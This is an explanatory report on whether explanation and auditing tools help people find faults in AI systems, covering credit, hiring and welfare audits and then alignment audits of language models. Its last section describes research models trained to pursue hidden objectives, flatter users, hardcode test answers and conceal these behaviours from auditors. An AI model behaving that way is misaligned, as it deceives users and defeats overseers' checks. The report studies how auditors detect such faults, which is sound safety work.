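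People affected by a decision may also need to spot a fault in it to challenge it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested 8,860 British adults for *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The note gives the researchers' views and doesn't set FCA policy. Participants imagined being each of five credit applicants in turn and decided whether to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. They earned money for correct answers.

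The control group saw an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. A second group saw only the features the algorithm used, with the importance and direction of each, which is close to what a SHAP chart shows. A third group saw these details plus averages and sources, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The table gives the control group's share of correct judgments and, for each other group, the difference from that share in percentage points.

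| Algorithm's decision | Data overview | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong refusal: incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong refusal: too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Wrong refusal: relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

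Knowing which features the algorithm had used made people slightly better at noticing that it had the wrong data about them, but worse at challenging flawed logic. Seeing the exact rule made them even worse at challenging it. Belton and colleagues suggest that people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule was any good. In the control group, 94% of people accepted the correct refusal, so they weren't simply challenging every refusal.

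A list of the features that an algorithm used also leaves out the ones it ignored. In the last of the wrong refusals, the algorithm ignored the applicant's income of £280,000, which was in the profile but not in the explanation. A SHAP chart can mislead in the same way, because it usually leaves out features that the model ignores.

Confidence was higher in the groups that performed worse. In the control group, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, compared with 4 to 6 points more in the other groups. The share who thought they had enough information was 62% in the control group and 12 to 16 points higher in the others. A lender that asked customers which explanation they preferred would therefore probably choose one that made them worse at spotting the lender's mistakes.

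The experiment is a limited test of explanations in general. Every group got some information, so the experiment doesn't compare an explanation with none, and the explanations were tables instead of charts. The right answer was also debatable in two of the cases. In one, participants were supposed to see that an applicant's high income outweighed debt-collection accounts, but a cautious lender might disagree.

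### Experiments in which explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest benefit, from a Siemens electronics factory. Every worker on one shift inspected 200 product images for missing, wrong or faulty parts. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and the model's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faulty and faultless products.

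| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers who saw heatmaps followed more of the model's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, without taking any longer. The model alone scored 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score would have done better by always following it, but nearly three-quarters of those with heatmaps beat it. The task probably suited heatmaps unusually well, because workers could compare the marked spot with the faultless product and see whether a part was missing. A fraud analyst who reads that a customer's age is high has no similar way to check whether the model is right.

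The second half of the table covers 113 American radiologists who looked for lung lesions. Defenders of post-hoc explanations cite these radiologists' gain in accuracy, which came from following the model more often rather than from catching its mistakes. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the model's correct predictions, up from 72.4%, and overruled fewer of its wrong ones. This improved accuracy because the model was usually right, but it could do harm with a biased model like Jabbour and colleagues'.

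In several other experiments, the model's advice helped but the explanation added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% when saliency maps were added, but the second increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the field's positive and negative results are both weaker evidence than their number suggests. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people advised by a model that was right 58% of the time ended up more accurate than the model, both without an explanation and with each of three kinds.

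Explanations may have benefits besides accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on parole decisions, explanations focused on fairness made people's decisions fairer. It also warns that judging such decisions by accuracy alone could encourage unfair ones.

Some positive results depend on which cases the researchers chose. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations led to better diagnoses, but the AI's advice was correct in every case. Anything that made clinicians more willing to follow that advice would have raised their accuracy, including a persuasive but wrong explanation.

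## What audits of lending, hiring and welfare systems find and miss

In these experiments, the researchers knew which predictions were wrong, but an auditor of a working system doesn't and has to decide what to look for. If auditors choose based on which software is free or which figure a law requires, they may never test for some serious faults.

### What auditors have to work with

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people at 24 organizations who audit AI systems or build audit tools. They counted checklists and statements of principle as tools, along with software, and sorted the tools by the stage of an audit each supports.

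| Stage of the audit | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering possible harms | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Getting access through the system's operator | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Analyzing performance | 116 | SHAP |
| Campaigning for change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |
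| Communicating the results | 2 | Google's Facets |

The counts add up to more than 390, so some tools must support more than one stage. Standards and performance analysis account for most of the total. SHAP was the most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub, and 33 of the 116 tools at that stage explained models or their training data. An auditor can therefore get a chart of feature scores for free, but will find much less help deciding which harms to investigate. Several interviewees also wanted tools for questions beyond fairness and explanation, and Ojewale and colleagues note that popular tools often don't test whether the model works at all, which is the most basic question.

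Some interviewees distrusted their tools. One at a startup was not convinced that some of the methods were valid. A government auditor pointed out that altered inputs "might not be realistic combinations of features". Marginal SHAP values have this weakness. Ojewale and colleagues note that official guidance often suggests tools such as SHAP, although critics consider Shapley values unsuitable for judging whether a procedure is fair.

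Much of an auditor's work has no dedicated tool. The same government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what a dataset's tables and columns meant, and the researchers found no audit tool for managing or processing data. Outsiders also have trouble getting data. One complained that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. A journalist was wary of inside access even when companies offered it, and preferred to study a system's outputs because they affect people directly.

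The collection is mostly English-language tools from Western organizations, and the researchers stopped adding to it in September 2023. It covers tools that auditors could use, so it gives only indirect evidence of what they find.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, came closer to showing how a tool changes an audit. They asked 11 practitioners to build a model to help teachers decide which students needed tutoring, using data on about 650 students at Portuguese schools. The participants then tried two free packages that measure and reduce unfairness, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. All had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used such a toolkit.

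Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to predicting categories when they saw that the toolkits supported this better. One said that the switch made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example code.

Changing the problem from predicting grades to predicting pass or fail can hide errors. Suppose the pass mark is 10 out of 20 and a model predicts grades two points too low for one group. A student in that group who would get 15 is predicted to get 13, which is still a pass, so a test based on pass or fail misses the error. Only students who would get 10 or 11 are wrongly predicted to fail. If the school uses the model just to identify students likely to fail, those may be the errors that matter most. But the participants changed the problem because of the software, and only two people in the study objected.

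Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether another feature might act as a proxy for the one they had dropped, as $x_1$ did for the protected attribute in the earlier lending example. Most participants copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to work out the consequences of choosing a particular fairness metric.

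Eleven newcomers with about half an hour to explore the toolkits may not represent people who use them every week. However, in a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of 24 practitioners said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work. The study of newcomers also provides unusually direct evidence linking the tools to the outcome, because participants explained aloud why they were changing the problem.

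### One ratio for hiring

In New York City, a law decides which figure auditors calculate. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{s_g/n_g}{\max_h\,(s_h/n_h)}$$

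Here $n_g$ is the number of applicants in group $g$ and $s_g$ is the number the tool selects. The denominator is the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with that law, although other discrimination laws apply.

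The impact ratio is popular partly because it is easy to calculate. An employer can compute it without knowing which applicants would have done the job well, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), a paper by people who built software for these audits. The paper calls the ratio "both limited and misleading" as a test of overall fairness. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified. A tool selects 40 men, all of them qualified, and 40 women, only 20 of them qualified. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, even though the tool has rejected 30 qualified women and only 10 qualified men.

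For hiring tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Suppose half the men and half the women score above it, but the 20 highest scorers out of 200 are all men. The ratio is again 1, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. While the city was still drafting its rules, the critique *Local Law 144* (2023) showed that the metrics then proposed for scoring tools would underestimate bias in a range of theoretical examples. Both this critique and the software builders' account attribute the problem to the metric.

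For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published results because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex, not sex alone. The audits therefore revealed possible problems without examining the models' inner workings.

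Missing data makes many of the better ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all $x$ missing applicants belonged to one group. That group's true selection rate would then lie between two limits:

$$\frac{s_g}{n_g+x}\;\le\;\text{rate}_g\;\le\;\frac{s_g+x}{n_g+x}$$

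In the earlier example, if there were 50 more applicants of unknown sex and all were women, the women's rate would be between 40/150 and 90/150. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the published ratio of 0.8 could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

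The law also lets auditors use "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did so. Some of these audits gave imaginary applicants random scores from a standard Python function. Random scores tend to produce ratios near 1 in any large sample, however biased the hiring tool is. Even with real data, an auditor may pool applicants from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Still, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

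Nobody knows how many required audits are missing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither may not have broken the law, because the law applies to a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered.

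Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the investigators collected, 96% were above 0.8, and the researchers suggest that employers' discretion may be one reason. An employer with poor results has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply or to keep the audit private, because publishing it could lead to a discrimination case. The 96% figure is compatible with Gerchick and colleagues' finding that most audits had at least one low ratio. If an audit has 15 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being low, the chance that at least one is low is about 46%.

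Auditors are free to do more than the law demands. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by some of the people who carry out these audits, describes a fuller version in which auditors also examine how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks. It treats both steps as necessary for a rigorous analysis of the ratios. But an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for this, and nearly all the audits Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the groups on the law's list, which leaves out age and disability.

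Simple tests of behavior can fill some of the gaps. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make decisions about people, includes a check that changes only the name on a made-up profile to see whether the decision changes. Another check compares scores, to catch cases where one group gets lower scores but the same decisions. *AgentFairBench* also warns that approval decisions alone can't reveal discrimination in pricing. For example, a bank could approve women and men at the same rate and still give women worse terms.

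### Apple Card

In November 2019, customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. A technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had offered him 20 times as much credit as his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience. Within days, the bank looked at both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

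For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed thousands of pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. It also ran a regression on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. A regression can estimate how much outcomes differ between women and men whose other characteristics, such as income and debt, are the same. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair-lending law.

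Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. The bank identified the factors behind its decision for everyone who had complained to the department, though a customer service agent had been unable to explain the difference to the entrepreneur.

The regression's result depends on which variables it holds equal. Suppose women's credit limits average $8,000 and men's $10,000, and the whole difference disappears when the analyst compares people with equally long credit histories. The regression would then show that the bank treats men and women with equally long histories alike, but not whether women's histories are shorter because of past discrimination, or whether the bank should rely on them so heavily. The department wrote that even lawful credit scoring can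 "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality". Its report doesn't list the regression's variables or give its estimates, so outsiders can't check how much the choice of variables affected the result.

Cickovic and Serafino cite the Apple Card case to illustrate why unreliable explanations matter. They note that women appeared to get lower credit limits although the model did not use gender, and say that feature attributions "struggle to explain" this outcome. They don't mention that the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Given that finding, the case is a poor example of a fault that an explanation library missed.

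It is a better example of a question that SHAP could not have settled. As with the protected attribute in the earlier lending example, a default chart would have had no bar for gender, whether or not the bank's decisions disadvantaged women. The regulator had to compare outcomes for women and men. The claim about SHAP is an inference from how it works, and the department doesn't say that anybody tried to answer the complaint with an explanation library.

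### From scores to reasons for refusal

The women who complained about low credit limits had no legal right to an explanation. Federal law, as the department described it in 2021, required lenders to explain a refusal of credit, but not the amount or terms of credit they granted.

A lender with a complicated model can use SHAP to choose the reasons it gives for refusing an applicant. It takes the few features that lowered the applicant's score the most and turns each into a phrase such as "too much card debt" or "credit history too short". Before calculating how much each feature lowered the score, the lender has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

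Suppose the model's score rises by 0.1 for each year of credit history and falls by 0.2 for each $1,000 of card debt. The lender refuses an applicant with nine years of history and $6,000 of debt. It could use either all applicants or only the approved ones as background data. As in the earlier linear examples, each SHAP value is the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average.

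| Background data | Average history | Average debt | SHAP value for history | SHAP value for debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 years | $4,000 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Card debt |
| Approved applicants | 16 years | $3,000 | −0.7 | −0.6 | Short history |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows, but the letters would give different main reasons. The stated reason affects what the applicant does next, because they can pay off debt fairly quickly but can only wait for a longer credit history. Random variation can also change the reasons, as it did for the German applicant whose top three features changed completely between two KernelSHAP runs. An auditor who reads only the letters could not detect either problem, because each letter is plausible by itself.

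After the complaints, Goldman Sachs and Apple invited some refused applicants to join a program that promised approval if they followed a set of instructions, such as paying down card debt and making every payment on time. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had been approved. A promise like this is more useful than a list of reasons because the applicant doesn't have to guess whether a change will be enough.

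### A glassbox model for welfare applications

Amsterdam tried to avoid hidden bias by choosing a model that people could read. The city's Smart Check, an Explainable Boosting Machine (the glassbox model from InterpretML), screened welfare applications to decide which needed investigation. An investigation can involve requests for bank records or an unannounced home visit. By the city's own figures, more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing.

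The best account of Amsterdam's welfare model is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city trained the model on 3,400 past welfare investigations, using 15 features such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. It deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. Officials defined fairness as applicants from every group having the same chance of being wrongly flagged.

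The city's analysts ran their first bias test in May 2022. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts also tested the caseworkers' decisions, which organizations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

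The model's glassbox form helped only a little with this problem. Officials could plot how an applicant's assets changed the score, but there were no curves for nationality or gender because the model didn't use them. To find out whom the model wrongly flagged, the analysts needed to know each applicant's group and whether the application contained errors. Because of how such models work, the charts could not have measured the bias, but the journalists don't blame them for hiding it.

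To correct the bias, the city gave less weight in training to past applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had contained errors, and more weight to similar Western applicants. Afterwards, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Neither result held up when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking out applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city stopped the pilot that November. It had spent an estimated €500,000 on development and €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

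The new weights may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the people caseworkers had previously chosen to investigate. Chance could also explain part of the reversal. If a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 10% of women in the long run, the rates in one pilot with 800 of each could differ by three percentage points.

Lighthouse Reports then found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had missed this bias, and a spokesperson confirmed that its analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The choice of groups determined what the audit found, and no chart or fairness metric would have revealed this bias unless somebody had thought to check parents. Lighthouse had reported a bias against parents in Rotterdam's welfare model in 2023, which probably made it more likely to check for one here.

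The auditors' access mattered as much as the question they asked. Lighthouse Reports explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that Amsterdam gave the journalists the models and documents, but privacy law barred the city from sharing data on individual applicants. The journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. According to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), the journalists had been able to run realistic scenarios on the Rotterdam model using anonymized data about residents. Outsiders who had only Amsterdam's Smart Check scores for a few volunteers would have had little chance of measuring how often the model wrongly flagged applicants.

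Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's official entry for Smart Check, lists the system as out of use but still presents it as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city stopped the pilot because the results did not support those claims, but they were still in the entry when the city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years later.

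### Why few failures trace back to a library

None of the sources on these cases shows that SHAP, LIME or another explanation library caused an auditor to miss a fault. Ojewale and colleagues warn that such tools may give users false confidence, but they don't name an audit that went wrong because of it.

Such failures would be hard to detect even if they were common. Almost two-thirds of UK financial firms that use AI compute Shapley values for some of it, but banks rarely publish their internal audits. The hiring audits are public only because of a law that requires ratios rather than explanations. Researchers also have more reason to write about a fault that a chart revealed than about a chart that looked normal, and if a chart looked normal despite a fault, nobody involved would know.

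Faults that an audit missed usually come to light when somebody examines the same system again, as Lighthouse did in Amsterdam. Even then, the cause of the miss is hard to establish. To attribute it to an explanation library, an investigator would have to show that similar auditors with a different tool would have found the fault, and an ordinary audit doesn't include that comparison.

New York State's Comptroller made a similar comparison for New York City's AI hiring law, but of reviewers instead of tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its workbook for these reviews or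 consulted the city's technology office, though it could have.

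## What audits of large language models find and miss

Researchers can compare auditing tools by training a large language model to have a particular fault, giving auditors different tools and counting how often each tool leads them to the fault. Ordinary audits lack this comparison. The fault in these "auditing games" is usually a habit, such as flattering users or inventing citations, whereas earlier studies of image models planted hospital tags and emoji patches.

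### Free tools for auditing language models

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests a language model by simulating situations in which it might misbehave. Each test starts with a "seed instruction", a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up software tools and their results, and adapts to whatever the tested model does. A judge model scores the finished conversations for behavior such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri* describes the tests run for the release, which used 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onward, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

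Petri is a black-box tool that comes with default scenarios, so a user can run it without deciding what to look for. Similarly, a SHAP user can get a chart without thinking about background data.

White-box tools work on a model's activations, the long list of numbers that the model holds at each token. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite this list, $h$, as a sum of a few features:

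$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, $a_i$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training pushes nearly all the $a_i$ to zero, so only a few features are active at any token. A person or another language model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it most. Auditors can download ready-made sparse autoencoders for some open models, including Goodfire's for Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma models.

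Activation readers give their results in prose. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as whether the model suspects a test. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns the activation $h$ into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If $\hat h$ is the rebuilt version and $\bar h$ the average activation, training tries to raise

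$$1-\frac{E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished readers scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't measure whether the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their readers' output contained false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, and more training hardly changed that rate. For example, the output for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. The researchers took these patterns into account when reading the output, but a newcomer who saw only fluent sentences wouldn't know to do this.

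### A model with a hidden goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors try to discover a language model's hidden objective. The researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on the documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why. To win, auditors have to discover that the model does whatever reward models would score highly if the documents were true, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette recipe.

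Three of four human teams found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four results are too few to compare tools, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), the researchers therefore gave the game to an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. It succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many investigators at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Much of the gain may come from trying more often, since four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Both figures may also overstate the investigator's ability, because the researchers developed it on the same game.

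Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the investigators could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained without those documents. The tool may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for the incriminating text. An outside auditor who downloads a general-purpose sparse autoencoder would not have that help.

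Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder that they had trained only on general text. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help the investigator. The natural-language autoencoder's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, and with them the investigator could find the hidden goal without seeing any training data. They did not reveal significantly more of the individual biases. The result also depended on the layer the researchers chose. Explanations from a natural-language autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and the researchers knew which layer to try from earlier work on the same model.

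Access to more data could make an investigator do worse. The invented documents were in the text from the first stage of training. Investigators who could search only that text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Those who could search the data from every stage seemed to assume that the fault came from a later stage, looked mainly there and won less often.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

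To find out whether such results hold for more than one fault, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and a tendency to grow more cheerful as a conversation goes on. They made four versions of the model for each behavior, 56 in total. Two versions learned the behavior from sample conversations and two from 40,000 documents describing it. Within each pair, one version was trained more strongly than the other not to admit to the behavior.

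The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. Ten guesses is generous, so the success rates are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how often an audit would succeed.

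| Tool added to chat | What the investigator receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers to its own messages | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | The model's continuations of many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | Many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | Many answers whose opening words were chosen in advance | 51.6% |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts of the 50 highest-scoring tests | 30.9% |
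| Honesty steering | Answers given while the tool pushes the activations toward "honest" | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them and gives the investigator the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same methods scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than plain chat. This is good evidence in favor of easy tools, because the convenient versions found many more faults.

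However, most of the gain came from models that had learned their behavior from documents. Using batch text completion, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those models when they had the weaker concealment training and 82.6% when they had the stronger. A model trained on documents would plausibly reveal what it had learned when asked to continue one. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of plain chat, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

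White-box tools had a smaller effect. On document-trained models with weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With stronger concealment training, they were three to four points worse than chat. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

### How a tool redirects the search

Petri scored only slightly below plain chat overall, but the investigators found different things with it. The planted behaviors included deferring to users even when they were wrong and withholding information from users who might harm animals.

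| Planted behavior | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri as well |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Protecting animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Both | 77 of 128 runs | 78 of 128 runs |

Petri is useful for detecting models that agree with everything, but an auditor worried about withheld information would do better without it. This difference doesn't show up in the totals, which are about the same with and without Petri.

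Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the losses partly to Petri's default scenarios, many of which give the model a chance to commit serious sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who had only chat. In half of those runs, they tested ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the chat-only investigators almost never raised. The researchers used 106 scenarios from the first version of Petri and note that these weren't designed to cover every kind of fault. Users can write more scenarios, but they have to think of what the existing ones miss.

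In another case, a sparse autoencoder helped by redirecting the search. One set of models was skeptical of proposed AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the document-trained version with weaker concealment training, the investigator found this behavior in one run of 16 using chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behavior in eight runs.

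This case has two weaknesses as evidence for sparse autoencoders. Sheshadri and colleagues picked it from hundreds of combinations of model and tool, so some improvements of this size would probably occur by chance. The model was also one of 12 on which they had refined their tools before the main experiment. Other tools did better on this model. The activation oracle found the behavior in 14 runs, and batch text completion and batch prefilling each found it in 15.

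None of the white-box tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. Like Amsterdam's bias against parents, this fault shows up only if somebody checks the right group. The clue came from batch user sampling, in which the model wrote messages in the user's place and invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

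### Why useful evidence went to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested their tools by checking whether each tool's output contained hints about the planted behavior. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audit. The researchers give three reasons.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered the manual version of text completion, investigators never used it. When they could choose the opening words of an answer, they often picked words that the model would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing new.

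Misleading output could also distract investigators from a search that was going well. Under honesty steering, models often produced false confessions, and investigators then searched for the faults described. On document-trained models with weaker concealment training, investigators did 11 percentage points worse with honesty steering than with chat alone, and five points worse with Petri.

Relevant evidence didn't help when investigators couldn't work out what it meant. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competition problems, a strong clue, but investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. For the model that grew steadily more cheerful, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly,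 but investigators mistook it for flattery.

The investigator in AuditBench is a language model, so any parallel with human over-trust is an inference, including the comparison with data scientists who had ready-made charts, stopped sooner and got more answers wrong. The experiment didn't measure whether a person who reads Petri's summaries also asks fewer questions. Anthropic found that its AI investigators sometimes struggled in ways a human wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so it cautions against drawing confident conclusions about which tools would help people. Haiku 4.5 is also well behind the leading models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger investigators may make better use of the same tools.

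### Planted faults and natural ones

A tool that finds planted faults may not find faults that arise by accident. Planting a fault usually involves a short period of extra training on a single topic, which can leave traces in the activations even when the model processes text on other topics. A white-box tool may detect these traces, but faults from ordinary training might not leave any.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still revealed the quirk much more readily in some of these models than in others. No method consistently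 made the quirk easiest to detect, but two ways of integrating it more closely into the model tended to hide it. One was to mix it into the model's normal training data, and the other was to train a fresh model on the quirky model's answers, which made the quirk dramatically harder to find. Sparse autoencoders produced so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Larger models may behave differently.

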